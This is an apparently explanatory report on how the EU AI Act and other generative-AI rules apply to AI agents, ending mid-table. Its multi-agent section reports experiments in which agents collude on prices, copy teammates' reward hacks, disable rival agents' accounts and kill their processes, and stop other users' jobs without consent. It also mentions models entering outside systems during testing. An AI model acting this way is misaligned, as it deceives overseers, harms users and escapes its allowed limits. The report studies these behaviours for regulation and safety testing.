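# Whether rules for generative AI can cover AI agents, and what an international agreement on safe agents would require

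## What AI agents are and how the existing rules are built

An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its environment and acts there with limited human direction, for example by running software, editing files or paying for goods. Agents run on the same technology as chatbots, and companies now use them to write software, answer customers and handle purchases. Most of the laws and frameworks in force for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) date from when chatbots were the typical product. Regulators, lawyers and researchers disagree about whether those rules also cover agents. The question is partly international because an agent that runs in one country can act on computers in another.

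### From a model to an agent

The core of such a product is an AI model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. An AI system is the model together with the interface, tools and settings that make it usable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

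An agent runs a generative model in a loop. The model still only produces text, but the software around it acts on some of that text. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to reorder whatever is running low. The software gives the model this instruction and a list of tools, such as one that reads the stock database and one that places orders. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to read the database. The software runs the query, appends the result to the text so far and runs the model again. The model may then output a plan, and after that an order for forty boxes of tea. The cycle repeats until an output marks the task as finished, or until a person or a preset limit stops it.

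The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, lists the parts of such an agent: a model, written instructions, memory, the ability to plan, tools, protocols for connecting to tools and other agents, controls, and logs. How a company assembles these parts determines the agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent may be able only to read a database, or also to change it, and it may work in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or call outside services. Its autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person has to approve a step. Human oversight can range from reviewing every action to looking through the log afterwards. Agents that operate a whole computer and browser, clicking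 and typing as a person would, have a far larger action-space than agents with a few specific tools.

A model's weights don't show what an agent built on it will have access to. *Governance & Regulation*, a chapter of an online survey of AI agents, compares a coding agent in a sandbox with the same model given access to email, calendars and financial accounts. The risks are very different, and a developer who has tested the model thoroughly may still not know which of the two a customer will build.

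In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude in charge of an office vending machine as a harmless demonstration. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of EU law, opens with this episode. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's and gave away a PlayStation. Models have improved a great deal since, but the episode is still useful because the losses came from a long run of small decisions, and from people who learned how to manipulate the agent, rather than from any single faulty output.

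A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, divide work or compete. The agents may work in sequence, with each one's output becoming the next one's input. A supervising agent may call specialist agents as if they were tools, or a swarm of agents may work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. The orchestration layer is the software that assigns tasks and passes messages. One company often runs the whole system, but shared protocols such as Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, also let agents from different companies interact. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* treats the two cases separately because orchestration under one provider raises different governance problems from interaction across company boundaries.

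"Agent" has no settled legal meaning, and IMDA states that there is no consensus on a definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many uncertain steps and interact with its environment with little to no human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses a looser definition, with "a degree of autonomy", and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. In a statute, these differences would decide whether the law covers a customer-service bot that can issue refunds.

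### Three designs for a rule

Lawmakers have so far avoided the problem by attaching duties to the use of a system, the developer of the model, or the output, rather than to agency.

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI by the risk of its application (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). For example, a system that screens job applicants would face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not. This is still the Act's main structure. It has four levels of risk, with outright bans at the top on practices such as social scoring, followed by a list of "high-risk" uses that includes CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. A ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or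 intimate images without consent, follows in December 2026. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The closest American counterpart is the general framework for managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. NIST added a Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. Organisations that follow the framework identify, measure and manage the risks of their own systems. It is voluntary, but according to *Governance & Regulation* it has become a de facto reference for federal procurement.

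Rules written for specific uses are hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. The Japan Times (2023) found one mention of the word "chatbot" in the 108-page 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, and according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), the proposal had no references to general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by mid-April 2023 members of the European Parliament were rushing to update the text. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of such systems surprised the EU's legislators. In Uuk's view, it is incomplete to say that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators and proved that regulators are always one product behind. Legislators did add a chapter on general-purpose AI before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

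That chapter puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many kinds of task and go into many products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. Above it, developers must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and most do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta has not signed the Code and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

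These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes powers ranging from requests for information to fines of 3% of global turnover and the recall of a model. The Commission has since sent providers its first formal requests for information.

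California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a compute threshold, but its duties apply to the developer as a company. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they depart from it. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful systems to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

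Content rules most clearly reflect the chatbot period. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to register their services, label AI-generated content, maintain the quality of their training data, and keep outputs within Chinese law and "socialist core values". The Measures still apply, and on 8 May 2026 three Chinese agencies built on them with a policy on "intelligent agents". Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) describes the policy as the formal entry of these agents into China's regulatory framework.

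The EU's content duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video, and people must be able to learn that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. If an agent negotiates with a supplier by email, a rule of this kind may require a notice that an AI is writing, but it does not govern what the agent buys.

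### The disagreement over agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission argues that agents need no new category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Act already defines both, so the duties for both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be factors in deciding whether to classify it as a systemic risk. In September 2026, in the same week that Google joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that models had entered outside systems during testing, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

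The critics mostly accept that the Act's definitions cover agents. Gardhouse and colleagues, for example, agree that most agents count as AI systems, but object that the Act regulates "artifacts", meaning models and systems whose risks can be identified in advance, while an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. If a customer connects a new tool to an agent after it has been classified, the risk rises, but the duties stay the same unless the new use is on the high-risk list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its account of compliance, where the provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

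Interaction between agents is a further difficulty. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) notes that the Code of Practice acknowledges harms that arise between agents when no single output is harmful, but offers no guidance on how to prevent them or whether model developers are responsible for them. According to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel found in September 2026 that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents, and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

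Existing rules cover more than outputs. The Code already has developers test their models with tools attached, over sequences of actions, and consider collusion with other AI systems. But the Code is for developers of the most capable models, and a company that buys access to such a model and builds an agent on it has no comparable duty to guard against misuse. The Commission seems right that the law covers agents, though it calls its own view of them preliminary. The critics' better argument is that the law may not require the right company to act when the risk appears.

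### Five questions to ask of any rule

The dispute becomes easier to follow, and to settle for a particular law, if one puts the same questions to each rule.

1. What triggers it? The triggers so far are compute, revenue, capability, intended use and type of content. A business that gives its agent permission to make payments normally crosses none of these thresholds by doing so.

2. Who must comply? The AI Act divides duties between the model's developer, the provider of the finished system and the deployer who uses it at work. The developer knows the model best and the deployer knows the setting, so each lacks part of what is needed to judge an agent. SB 53 applies to developers alone, and as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, its focus on large ones may miss a highly capable agent from a smaller firm.

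3. When does it apply? The Commission holds that the duties for the most advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, written around the moment a product goes on the market, and that using its enforcement powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

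4. What must be reported? Laws differ on which events count and on the deadline, which is 15 days for most incidents in California and 72 hours in New York. In the EU the duty to report a serious incident also depends on a causal link to the AI, and that link can be hard to establish when the model, the tools and the settings come from different firms.

5. Who can enforce it? In the EU the answer is the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models and national authorities for most systems. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue, so a person whom an agent has harmed must look to other law.

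## Why testing one model says little about many agents acting together

Rules for model developers rely heavily on tests in which the developer gives the model sets of tasks, often with access to tools, and looks for dangerous abilities or patterns of bad behavior. We can learn something from these tests about how an agent built on that model will behave alone, but much less about how thirty such agents will behave when they share a codebase, or how two companies' agents will bargain over a price.

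A small experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why. Each agent in a group of nine could send a request to A, send it to B, or wait. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In some groups all nine agents had the same arbitrary number in their prompts, and in others each agent had a different one. Across 24 groups, the agents chose A almost equally often with identical numbers (160 times out of 216) and different ones (158 times). But the different numbers changed the mix of choices inside each group, which let nine groups complete all their jobs. Measuring only how often an agent picks A would not have revealed this effect.

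### The ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act compatibly. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and it covers any outcome that leaves everyone worse off than necessary, even if nobody is hostile. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high together.

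In one example of miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the problem doesn't depend on its age. Each copy follows its own country's rule, so both would pass separate tests, and a tester would find the problem only by running them together.

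Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of the same Claude model. Each had instructions to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. With two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. None of the instructions was harmful, and a tester who gave the task to one agent alone would have seen ordinary programming. A useful test therefore needs several agents with incompatible instructions.

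Collusion is the hardest of the three to see in a single agent. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by using the public listings. Much simpler programs may already have done something similar. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. An auditor who examined one seller's agent would find only that it seeks profit, which is legal. To detect collusion, the auditor would have to run several agents in one market and compare their prices with competitive ones. The EU's Code of Practice has developers consider collusion, but a developer can't easily run such a test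 with competitors' agents.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because there the agents' own goals pull away from the desired outcome and greater ability may make things worse. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- information that some agents have and others lack
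- network effects, including the spread of errors and failures that strike many agents at once
- selection pressures that favour harmful traits
- feedback loops and other unstable dynamics
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- abilities or goals that emerge only in the group
- new openings for attackers

Rules that depend on capability tests may miss abilities that emerge when agents work together, if the tests cover only agents working separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The gap overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. Within the code assigned to the separate agents, the two methods were similarly efficient at finding flaws. But the two lists had only 12 flaws in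 common, so a test of agents working separately would have been a poor guide to which flaws the group could find.

### Two illustrative calculations

The following numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a job passes through 50 steps, each done correctly 99% of the time, and that any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

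0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a chain has 50 steps, each 99% reliable and independent of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. An industry executive quoted in Mohanty's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) describes the risk as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. That gives a 50% failure rate instead of the exact 39.5%, so it is only a rough guide for long chains. For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.98% reliable.

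Real chains can do better than this if agents notice and repair mistakes, or worse if an early mistake causes later ones. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles at the start, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A regulator who knows only how reliable one step is can't predict how a particular chain will perform. The test has to cover the whole chain, at the length the operator plans to use and with the same handovers between agents.

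The second calculation concerns checking. Suppose three agents review each piece of work, and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three run on one model and share its blind spots, the same errors can get past each of them, and the combined miss rate can be as high as 10%. That is a hundred times worse, although each reviewer's own score hasn't changed.

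Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two reviewers each missed 10% of errors, and their misses were correlated to the same degree, both would miss 0.01 + 0.77 × 0.09, or about 7.9% of errors, instead of 1%. Forecasting isn't code review, so this shows only how large the effect could be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. A rule that only requires several automated checks may therefore add little safety. It would be better to plant known errors in the work and count how many all the checkers miss.

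### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn it from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. They could honestly fail the faulty test, report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

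When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

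Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well only if the system hadn't yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

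Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no work was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, and ended at 12% in networks where they posted warnings. The comparison between neighbours wasn't randomised, and some problems may have tempted more agents than others. The experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label give better causal evidence.

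Other reasons for caution are that about four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and that all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it would be unwise to approve a model for all teams because it did well in one.

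A regulator who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have found a fairly well-behaved model. To learn how agents influence each other, the regulator would have to give them a shared record, plant an example of cheating in it, and measure how they respond. The regulator would also have to test the automatic check, because its mistaken approval had a strong effect. That check is usually part of the software around the agents, and the model's developer may never see it.

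### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also become less safe without any agent breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money.

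A single agent mostly protected the patients, but a team of one manager and eight programmers, all on the same model, protected them much less. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so more capable models did not consistently make worse teams. Neither a test of the model alone nor a test of the team on another task would have predicted the sepsis result.

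Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Using an AI model to read the transcripts, they found that agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they found it. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. They accounted for less of the gap on the news recommender task, where the link held consistently for only one model. Hammond and colleagues had listed the diffusion of accountability among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that it measurably affected safety.

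Reviews by other agents made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any file. In a separate set of consulting tasks, adding an independent ethics lead raised teams of Claude Opus 4.1 above the single agent's score for ethical conduct. The study tested only Anthropic's models, so the remedies may not work for others.

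Better training of the individual agents may not solve this. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task because an agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited is also dangerous. Whoever assembles the team should be responsible for the safety of the finished product. A rule could require that party to test the complete product against its safety goal and to show which agent or person has the authority to fix it. A certificate for the underlying model would not meet either requirement.

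### One agent for everyone, or one each

In the sepsis experiment, all the agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people who share a resource. It tested five models in 77 scenarios and compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted jobs done overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per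 run, which Opus 5 agents never did.

A test set in a fully booked clinic showed the cause more clearly. The agents had to fit in urgent patients and find new times for the people they displaced. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 96.8% of cases as coordinator and 92.8% as a team. When the facts arrived over several calls, it still succeeded in 92.6% of cases as coordinator but only 56.9% as a team. The model could clearly do the work, but the team often failed when the information was scattered. In many of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, an agent had all the facts and still didn't book the patient.

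Group orders and bookings often went wrong because of timing. One user would make a specific request, such as only a side dish, and another user's agent would place the order. Paliskara and colleagues found that the request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of runs, but was in the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67%. They then reran the failed Opus 5 cases, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request made it into the order in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the change. Putting one lead agent in charge of checkout did no better than rerunning the cases unchanged.

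The comparison somewhat favours the coordinator, since it has everyone's requests in one place. A coordinator is also often unrealistic, because rival companies will not hand their plans to a shared agent. And separate agents can do better. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Most of these failures are conflicts in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because the users' goals differ. Testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal them, however careful the examiner, because each request was within the model's ability. Tests should cover the shared calendar, queue or checkout, with as many agents as it will have to serve, and the company that runs it is best placed to do this.

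### Whether simulated groups resemble real ones

One can object that all these groups are artificial. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet all at once, and Paliskara and colleagues made every budget and calendar too small. Real groups may have more slack and more human attention. They will probably also be more varied. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to have different histories and not to all be copies of Claude. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation simple enough to analyse may be too inaccurate to predict anything.

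The objection is right about the percentages, so the 94% should not be read as an estimate of how often deployed agents cheat. But it doesn't justify testing models alone, since a single agent resembles a deployed group even less than the experiments do. The experiments show that a model can behave very differently in a group even when its weights are unchanged, and they don't need to match any particular deployment to show this.

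Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic designed its contest between programming languages after observing similar behaviour in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that carried out an attack using exploits other agents had shared on a message board. Paliskara and colleagues count the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident among the serious harms that multi-agent systems have already caused.

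A stronger practical objection is the amount of computation needed to test agents together. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once, with teams of Opus 5 agents, means processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so no rule could require testing every combination of agents that might meet. Hammond and colleagues add that developers would have to test their agents together, which commercial secrecy discourages, and suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes.

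How much testing is feasible depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation governs every agent, it can test the whole system before release, including with planted errors. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, the platform could make a joint test a condition of entry. On the open internet, there is no central authority, and nobody can assemble all the agents in advance.

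For agents on the open internet, regulators would have to rely more on monitoring after release, which requires identifiers and logs that connect actions to agents. They would also have to assess the combined effect of small events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 assess incidents one at a time, and so can miss harm that builds up across many minor ones.

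## How the EU AI Act classifies agents and assigns duties

The AI Act does not contain the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the European Commission considered adding agent concepts through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, but chose not to. A company that builds or uses an agent therefore has to work out its duties from definitions that the EU wrote for AI in general. It has to determine whether it has a model, a system or both, what the system is for, whom it communicates with, and who counts as its provider.

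### Model, system or both

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality". The European Commission relies on these two definitions for its view that agents need no category of their own. Because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of product, the Commission says only that an agent "typically" contains a general-purpose AI model.

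Hacker and Holweg reach almost the same conclusion from computer science in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, a working paper from April 2026. They define a model as the function y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ the weights. An agent is more than this function, so they class it as a system. They also argue that an agent's actions, such as bookings or payments, count as outputs under Article 3(1). The article lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", but they read these as examples and argue that every action starts as text or numbers from the model.

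The Act attaches different duties to models and systems. A company can put a model on the market, but only a system can have a deployer or be high-risk. A company that adds instructions, tools or a document search to someone else's model generally does not become a model provider. Under the Commission's approach, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, the company would have to retrain the model with roughly a third of the original computing power. Most companies that build agents therefore fall outside the chapter on general-purpose models.

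### How autonomy can make a model a systemic risk

The compute threshold in Article 51 only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of these criteria includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the Commission considers that these factors can be decisive.

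Suppose a developer trains a model with half the threshold amount of computing power, but the model can operate a browser and work unattended for a day. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk. Under Article 55, the developer would then have to evaluate the model, manage its risks, including those from its use in agents, and report serious incidents.

However, the designation applies to a model, and the duties fall on its developer. If a customer builds an agent on a small model and gives it payment rights and administrator passwords, Annex XIII offers no way to designate the agent. Hacker and Holweg warn that such an agent's tools and wide use may make it as risky as one built on a designated model. They expect this gap to widen as small models improve.

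The Act's bans reach further because some don't depend on what the provider intended. Hacker and Holweg argue that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply if the system is capable of the prohibited behaviour. If an AI sales agent told to sell more exploited confused elderly customers and caused them significant harm, both the company that sold the agent and the company that used it could be in breach. The Commission likewise notes that providers may need to build in safeguards against such behaviour.

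### What the agent is for

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. So an agent that manages job applications may be high-risk, while one that books restaurant tables is normally subject only to transparency duties, even if both run on the same model with the same tools.

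An agent sold for any task is harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg argue that a system is not high-risk merely because it is general-purpose. They point to Article 25(1)(c), under which a customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. This rule would be redundant if every general-purpose system were already high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published a month later, takes nearly the opposite position. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising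 shows the agent ranking job applicants.

Hacker and Holweg's argument doesn't defeat this reading, because Article 25(1)(c) still has a purpose when a customer ignores a provider's clear exclusion of high-risk uses. But the draft stretches the word "intended" by treating what is foreseeable as evidence of what the provider intended, although the Act separates intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hogan Lovells notes that the draft could bring both providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules. Sellers of general agents would probably respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their documents, which would move the duties to their customers. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's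 *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

A provider can't escape high-risk status by having a person approve the results. In the draft, the European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It is something the Act requires of high-risk systems, and so can't be a reason to exempt them. It matters only for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems that do one of four things:

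- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of finished human work
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make

Giving an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparation, but recommending a decision in a particular case does not. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work.

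The draft also addresses companies that split a high-risk task among several agents. If the agents' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. A part that would qualify for the exemption by itself, such as a tool that only sorts documents, then no longer qualifies. This is sensible because the provider has to assess the whole group, and little can be learned about a group by testing one agent.

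But this only helps if the group has a high-risk purpose. The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and it leaves out some powerful agents. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops worldwide. A single mistake could disable a vast number of machines, yet the agent fits none of the high-risk categories.

### What an agent has to disclose

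Article 50(1) requires providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, apply this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. An agent that phones a garage to arrange a repair would have to identify itself as an AI and name the car's owner.

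A provider often can't know in advance whom its customers' agents will contact. In that case, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, for example when it asks for authorisation or relies on the output of another AI.

The duty to name the principal goes further than the Act. Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added a duty. The guidelines also conflict with Hacker and Holweg's earlier reading that an agent emailing a restaurant need not disclose anything, because the recipient doesn't interact with the system directly. The Commission counts email as a means of interaction. A company that relied on the narrower reading would now be taking a risk, although the guidelines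 are not binding. The Commission has approved the text, but the guidelines become applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages (European Commission, 2026). The duty in Article 50(1) has already applied since 2 August.

Article 50(1) protects natural persons, so it does not cover contact between two agents. The guidelines exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems", including agents, if the output is not meant to reach a person. Two companies' purchasing agents can therefore agree on a price without either disclosing that it is an AI or whom it represents. The exclusion does not apply when an agent deals with a person through another agent. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether it applies if a manager later reads the resulting contract.

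Disclosure between agents could serve a different purpose, letting each side know what the other has permission to agree to. Hacker and Holweg propose two measures that are not in the AI Act. The first is a "traffic light" for contracts, in which each principal chooses a standard level of authority for its agent. People would see a colour, and other agents would receive a certificate that software can check. The second is a list, set by law, of deals that no agent may conclude without extra safeguards, such as the sale of core assets or commitments above perhaps €1 million.

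### When the rules apply

The current dates below come from the Official Journal version of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. Law firms' summaries disagree on some of the dates. For example, Arthur Cox gives August 2026 as the original deadline for AI in regulated products, but it was August 2027. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the timetable for public authorities as unclear, although the final text sets a date.

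| Rule | Original date | Current date |
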